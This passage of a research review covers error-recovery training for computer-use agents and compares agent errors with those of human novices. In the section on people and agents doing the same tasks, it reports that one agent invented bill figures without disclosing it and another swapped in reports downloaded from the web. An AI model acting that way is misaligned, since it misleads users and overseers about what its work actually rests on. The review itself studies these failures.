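Hu and colleagues' pipeline, ReRail, produces longer recoveries from mistakes that stay hidden. A language model turns each task in MyPCBench into a graph of operations, such as reading a number in a document and then ordering that many items. A program runs the graph on a fresh copy of the computer and records the correct value at every step. Of the 184 tasks, 135 passed the checks at this stage.

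Joining these tasks gave 477 workflows, 377 of them for training. To test the automatic checks, the researchers changed intermediate values, for example by moving a date, and kept only workflows whose checks detected at least half of the changes. A recovery that passes these checks could therefore still contain an error.

As in the recovery test, ReRail traced each failed run to its root cause and replayed it to a point up to 25 steps later. From there, the model being trained, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, tried to finish the task with a hint that identified the wrong step. If eight attempts failed, a second hint added the evidence that contradicted the mistake, and after eight more failures, a third also listed the affected data. For a miscounted trophy order, the first hint might identify the count, the second might add the document with the right number, and the third might add the order itself. If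 the model still failed, a separate teacher model got one attempt with the fullest hint.

ReRail kept the first attempt that passed the final check. It then removed the hint and anything in the model's response that could only have come from it. The finished example contains the task, the flawed history and a successful recovery, so the model learns to find the problem without being told that there is one. The training set has 8,577 of these recoveries, averaging 60 steps, and about two-thirds involve several applications.

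The researchers also trained a copy of the model on a similar amount of text from successful runs of the same workflows. The table compares both copies with the original. The first three result columns cover the original model's own failures, averaged over the six takeover points. In the columns for finished tasks, a task counts as finished if any of three runs succeeded.

| Training examples | Mistakes noticed | Credit earned after a mistake | Tasks finished after a mistake | MyPCBench | Odysseys |
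|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 5.0% | 0.2% | 9.2% | 24.1% |
| Successful runs | 23.6% | 10.7% | 0.3% | 13.8% | 28.4% |
| Recoveries | 35.2% | 16.1% | 1.9% | 24.5% | 34.9% |

Training on recoveries worked clearly better than training on successes, but it didn't produce an agent that reliably repairs its work. The model detected many more mistakes and received three times as much credit, but it completed fewer than one task in 50, and none when it took control at least 20 steps after the mistake.

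The improvement on ordinary tasks was larger. Some of it came from extra practice, since training on successful runs alone added 4.6 of the 15.3 points gained on MyPCBench and 4.3 of the 10.8 gained on Odysseys. The Odysseys gain is better evidence of a transferable skill, because Odysseys uses live websites, while the training workflows came from MyPCBench's own tasks.

### Whether training on smooth successes weakens recovery

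When a model is trained only on successful runs, every earlier step in its training examples was right and every next action advances the task. The model may therefore learn to act as if its last action worked. Bang and colleagues suspected that this had happened to their specialist models, but their comparison couldn't isolate the effect of the training.

GUI-Reflection partly supports this. Its base model recognised 51.07% of failed actions, but only 21.55% after ordinary training on phone and computer screens. Its recognition of successful actions rose from 74.46% to 94.36%, so the model had become much more likely to judge that an action had worked. But this training taught it to locate elements, read text, and describe and answer questions about screens. It didn't use recordings of successful runs, so a lack of failures in such recordings can't explain the decline. Several kinds of narrow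 training may weaken a model's ability to recognise failed actions.

In Hu and colleagues' comparison, training on successful runs instead slightly increased the share of mistakes that the model noticed. But one round of training may be too little to cause harm, and Qwen3.5 may already have learned from many successful runs.

A convincing experiment would train several copies of one base model on increasing amounts of success-only data. A second set of copies would get the same amounts of data, but with some successes replaced by examples of recovery from mistakes. Every copy would then be tested on recovering from the same mistakes. If recovery declined as success-only training increased, even while ordinary task performance improved, and the recovery examples prevented the decline, success-only training would be the likely cause. Repeating the test with an explicit instruction to recover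 would show whether the models could no longer recover or just didn't do so unprompted.

### Whether leading models would gain as much

It is hard to tell from public statements how leading models learn to recover. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, which is too general to show how much corrected failures contributed. Bu and colleagues at Alibaba give a much fuller account, but they trained older Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and the larger one scored 47.4% on OSWorld, far below the leaders.

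Leading developers may already get some of the benefit from reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on attempts that include its own mistakes. Results from small models suggest that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically improve recovery. In *ReflectPO* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning reduced an 8-billion-parameter model's errors but left its recovery rate almost unchanged. A version that also trained reflection raised complete recovery by a further 2.7 points. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) trained a model of the same size on new attempts after its own failed tool calls and improved its error recovery by 5.7%.

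Simple exercises would probably add little to a leading model. GPT-4o already recognised 93% of failed actions in GUI-Reflection's test, about as many as the small model did after special training. Longer recoveries look more promising, because even GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 missed most of the hidden mistakes in their own failed workflows. ReRail's hints also come from known correct values, so a developer could use them without a stronger model to copy. The teacher in Hu and colleagues' experiment made 3,350 attempts, so it could have supplied at most 39% of the recoveries.

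Leading models will therefore probably benefit too, but not as much. GPT-5.5 already completes 85.0% of MyPCBench within three runs, so another 15.3 points would take it past 100%. It has much more room to improve on workflows that already contain a mistake, where it finished at most 25.5%, but the 35-billion-parameter model's completion rate on those workflows rose by less than two points.

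## Whether agent errors resemble those of human novices

In one of the failed runs that Hu and colleagues collected, the user wanted the wage figure from his most recent filed tax return. EvoCUA-32B had the returns for 2024 and 2023 on the same screen and opened the one for 2023, a mistake a hurried person could easily make. Hardly anyone would make the error in another run, where Qwen3.5-35B-A3B reached the last page of an order for ten trophies, then clicked the same spot more than sixty times without placing the order.

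If agents mostly make the mistakes a hurried person would, that supports the view that they have a general skill, like that of a capable newcomer. They would also be easier to supervise, because people have a good sense of where newcomers go wrong. If errors like the sixty useless clicks are more typical, experience with human colleagues is a poor guide to what an agent can do.

### Slips, lapses and mistakes

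Much research on human error uses a distinction from psychologists Donald Norman and James Reason. As *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) explains, a mistake is a wrong plan, however well the person carries it out. A slip is a wrong action while carrying out a right plan, such as typing the wrong number or pointing to the wrong cell. A lapse is a failure of memory, often caused by having too much to remember. Reason's scheme also includes violations, which *OntoPret* (2025) describes as intentional, such as taking a shortcut.

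Someone who means to add up column C but selects column D has made a slip. If they select column C as intended but wrongly think its after-tax prices are pre-tax, they have made a mistake. A reader may not be able to tell from the finished spreadsheet which one happened.

Beginners should be especially prone to mistakes caused by missing knowledge. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) describes a related scheme from the 1970s, in which experienced people follow established rules, such as checking first whether a machine is plugged in. People without a suitable rule have to work out what to do from general knowledge.

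Field studies of office work partly support this. *Some surprising differences between novice and expert errors in computerized office work* (Prümper, Zapf and colleagues, 1992) reports on 174 clerical workers observed at their normal jobs. Experts made fewer errors from missing knowledge but otherwise made about as many errors as novices. However, experts spent less time dealing with their errors. *Error handling in office work with computers* (Brodbeck, Zapf and colleagues, 1993) analyses 1,155 errors by 198 German clerical employees, who spent about 10% of their computer time handling errors.

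That last figure makes it less surprising that agents on *OSWorld 2.0* spent under 7% of their activity on recovery and repair. People evidently don't spend most of their day fixing errors either, though the measures differ and the German employees used software from more than thirty years ago.

### What each profile would look like

An agent that made mistakes like a human novice would have most trouble with unfamiliar software. It would look in the wrong menu, misunderstand a technical term or forget to save. It would usually notice when something had visibly gone wrong, even if fixing the problem took a long time, and it would find quick, simple tasks easier than long ones.

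An agent whose errors were unlike a human novice's would fail at things people barely notice doing, such as waiting for a page to load, yet complete work that would exhaust a person. It might repeat an action that clearly has no effect, or invent the contents of a file it couldn't read.

Many individual agent errors resemble those of human novices. Bu and colleagues show an agent in an export dialog about to save an image before changing its name to the one the user requested. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) finds three recurring problems when agents work through graphical interfaces: they can't find the right control, they don't complete a program's sequence of steps, or they stop without checking that the result exists. People learning to use a spreadsheet make the same kinds of mistakes.

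### Where the failures begin

Hu and colleagues sorted the root causes of their agents' failed runs into 12 types in four groups. The table lists the two most common types in each group.

| Group | Share of root causes | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 21.2% | Inventing data (9.1%), using the wrong scope, such as the wrong year (8.1%) |
| Perception | 36.1% | Actions with no useful effect (12.6%), misjudging progress (9.7%) |
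| Execution | 19.1% | Choosing the wrong control (7.3%), missing the right one (6.0%) |
| Termination | 23.5% | Running out of steps (12.7%), stopping too early (10.8%) |

Planning and perception together account for 57.3% of the agents' errors. Hu and colleagues estimate that execution errors make up 84.3% of root causes in AgentNet, a collection of about 22,600 human demonstrations. At face value, these figures suggest that people usually know what to do but make mistakes doing it, while agents more often misread the screen or choose the wrong plan.

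The comparison is much weaker than it looks, partly because the AgentNet figure comes from a sample of 100 demonstrations. AgentNet's demonstrations are also short and mostly confined to one program, which gives people few chances to plan badly. They average 18.8 steps, and only 7.2% involve more than one program, compared with about 60 steps and 68.4% for the agents' test runs.

The two sets of errors were also selected differently. The agents' data leave out every error that an agent corrected, whereas AgentNet includes errors that people made while demonstrating a task, even those with no lasting effect. If an agent misclicked fifty times, corrected every misclick and then used the wrong year's figures, its data would list a planning error as the root cause and omit the misclicks.

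The people in AgentNet weren't a sample of novices, and since they knew the goal, one would expect their errors to be mostly slips. Real beginners would probably make more planning errors, which would bring the mix of human errors closer to that of the agents.

The categories are debatable. Actions with no useful effect count as perception errors, but some are arguably execution failures. Moving the whole type would cut the combined share of planning and perception to 44.7% and raise execution to 31.7%. But choosing the wrong control can be a mistake rather than a slip. In one run, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B created five events in the computer's own calendar program instead of the web calendar the user had named, so nobody received an invitation. If the agent thought the two calendars were interchangeable, that was a mistake in Norman and Reason's sense. The clearest slips, missing the right target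 and entering the wrong text or value, make up only 11.8% of the root causes.

Running out of steps has no real human counterpart, because office workers aren't cut off after 150 actions. Most of the test cases also come from three fairly weak open models, so the mix of errors might be different for the leading models.

### Tasks that people find easy

Another approach is to compare which tasks are hard for people and which are hard for agents. *OSWorld 2.0* classes a workflow as easy for people if annotators expected a skilled user to finish it in under 30 minutes, and hard if they expected it to take more than two hours. A workflow counts as easy for agents if five models averaged a partial score above 70%, and hard if they averaged below 30%.

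By these definitions, 76.3% of the workflows that were hard for people were also hard for agents. Only 11.1% of the workflows that were easy for people were also easy for agents, while 44.4% were hard for agents. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes the mismatch to short tasks that need quick reactions or a careful look at an image or video, such as the one with the moving pop-up.

The percentages are consistent with groups of 9 easy, 61 medium and 38 hard workflows, which add up to the test's 108. The 11.1% is therefore one workflow out of nine, and one more success would have doubled it. Even if agents could complete 30% of all such workflows, they would complete at most one in a random set of nine about a fifth of the time. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from below 1% to about 48%.

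The 76.3% is based on more tasks, but it is also weaker evidence than it seems. The same counts imply that agents found 68 of the 108 workflows (63%) hard, so knowing that a workflow takes people a long time raises the chance that agents will struggle with it only from 63% to 76%.

The definition of "easy for agents" was also strict for the models of June 2026, whose average scores on the whole test were far below 70%. Newer models would move some workflows into the easy group, but their errors would not necessarily become more like those of humans. A beginner may also fail a task that takes a skilled person 25 minutes, so these figures are weak evidence about novices in particular.

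*OS-Omni* (2026), a test covering several operating systems, describes a similar difference qualitatively. People cope well with small changes to an interface, dialogs and unclear save states, but can be slow at repetitive data entry. Agents can be efficient when the screen is simple and the goal is explicit, but they struggle with crowded layouts and with remembering details over a long task.

### Following the steps inside a task

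*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test from NVIDIA released in September, follows an agent's progress step by step, because final scores don't show what the agent was doing when it got stuck. It divides 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals, most of which depend on earlier ones. People labelled each step of recorded runs with the subgoal it aimed at, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. They spent more than 5,000 hours producing 67,264 labels.

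The team uses GPT-5.6 Sol to score new runs. It agreed with the human labels on whether a subgoal was completed 94.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for a second person. An agent completes a task only if it completes every subgoal that people had marked as possible. The middle columns of the table show the share of actions that made progress, and the last column shows the average number of steps an agent spent on an impossible subgoal.

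| Model | Tasks completed | Clicks | Drags and pointer moves | Steps on an impossible subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 92.5% | 74.3% | 12.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.4% | 88.0% | 44.9% | 39.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 89.0% | 73.9% | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 86.9% | 66.5% | 17.8 |
| MiniMax M3 | 28.9% | 39.0% | 24.2% | 80.7 |

Claude Opus 5 had scored 83.4% on OSWorld-Verified, about eight points higher. The new tasks use an average of 3.45 programs, compared with 1.34 on OSWorld, but the grading also differs, so the gap doesn't measure the extra difficulty exactly. The top four models in the table are nine tasks apart.

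MiniMax M3 often made errors that look like simple slips, such as missing the X when trying to close a window. Stronger models rarely made such errors. Sonnet 5 was much worse at dragging than Opus 5 but completed slightly more tasks, which suggests that poor mouse control is no longer what limits the leading models on this test.

The agents' stranger errors involve persistence. In one run, Opus 5 spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to the subgoal but still completed every subgoal, so a test that checked only the result would have missed the error. Sonnet 5's 40 steps on impossible subgoals are easier to understand. Some of these subgoals involve a menu option that doesn't exist, and a person new to the program might also spend a long time looking for it.

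### People and agents on the same tasks

The most direct evidence comes from *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025), which compared people and agents on the same 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The researchers hired 48 freelancers with relevant professional experience, three for each task, and tested four agents: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands with either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.

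At a high level, people and agents worked alike, sharing 83.0% of their workflow steps, almost always in the same order. But the agents wrote programs for nearly everything, including slides and logos, while people mostly used ordinary applications. On tasks that both completed, agents took 88.3% less time. But their success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's.

Some of the agents' errors would be unremarkable in a junior employee, such as grouping data by date without being asked. Others would get the employee into serious trouble. One agent couldn't extract the figures from photographed bills, so it made up plausible ones and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so. Another had trouble reading the company reports it had been given and downloaded different ones from the web.

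Invented figures don't fit neatly into the scheme for classifying human errors. They resemble violations, but violations are deliberate, and the agent's written reasoning contained no decision to deceive. Wang, Shao and colleagues suggest that training may encourage this behaviour by rewarding agents for producing an output without checking how they produced it. When the researchers showed an agent how a person had done the task, it read the bills one at a time and got the right result, so poor image recognition can't be the whole explanation.

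The freelancers also reread their instructions during long tasks and often checked intermediate results. Some agents checked their output too, but rereading instructions set the freelancers apart. The habit may only compensate for limited memory, but it could also help people avoid dropping requirements, an error that spoils many of the agents' long workflows.

*Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also found both similarities and differences between agents and people. The study analysed recordings of 30 tasks by 16 people, eight sighted and eight blind, and by an agent in two set-ups, one with a screen reader. Each recording was labelled at several levels, from single keystrokes to methods such as searching or editing. Agents resembled people more in their methods than in their individual actions, but they made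 fewer corrections, sought help less often and showed less recovery behaviour.

Agents may make fewer corrections partly because they make fewer slips, such as typing errors. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since agents showed little awareness of their own errors in other tests. The labels are also imperfect, because a language model assigned the methods and agreed with human annotators on only about 80% of actions.

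Neither study compares agents with novices. The freelancers were professionals, and the study of sighted and blind users wasn't designed to recruit novices. The students tested in OSWorld were new to the software and would be a better comparison group, but their scores don't show what kinds of errors they made.

### Whether strange errors mean shallow skill

Agents' errors only partly resemble those of human novices. Some look human, such as picking the wrong year, overlooking a file name or failing to find a menu. Others don't, such as missing a pop-up because it moved during several seconds of reasoning, clicking one spot sixty times or inventing a bill without saying so.

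This alone doesn't make the agents' skill shallow. The blind participants in Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues' study worked entirely by keyboard, yet they usually used the same methods as sighted people to complete a task. An unusual way of working can cause unusual difficulties without any lack of understanding, especially when designers had other users in mind.

Some evidence suggests that interfaces cause part of the agents' trouble. *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (2026) started with interfaces that followed ten well-known rules for human usability, then revised the interfaces to suit agents as well, for instance by making the program's state easier for an agent to see. In one comparison, the success rate of the Agent S3 framework rose from 18% to 45%. The results varied widely, but this gain suggests that the agent could do many of the tasks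 once it could tell what was happening.

The sixty clicks are harder to excuse, because the order page kept returning to the same two states and the agent didn't use this evidence that clicking wasn't working. A person who understood what an order button does would have tried something else much sooner. The agent seems to have continued a routine after it stopped making sense, as the shallow view predicts, though this agent ran on a much weaker model than the leading ones.

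*OSWorld-Pro* is a better test of shallowness than the strangeness of any one error. Some of its tasks use unfamiliar versions of Linux and its desktop. Qwen 3.8 27B completed 12.7% of these, compared with 43.6% of tasks involving uncommon programs. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 60.8% and 82.1% respectively, while GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the unfamiliar systems (78.5% against 76.1%). The two groups contain different tasks, so these figures only roughly measure how well skills carry over. Still, they suggest that shallowness varies a good deal between models, even between two that complete almost the same share of tasks overall.

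This unfamiliar pattern of errors affects how people need to supervise agents, whatever its cause. A manager can usually skim the parts of a new employee's report that anyone could get right, but needs to check those parts of an agent's report too, including whether the agent opened a document before summarising it.
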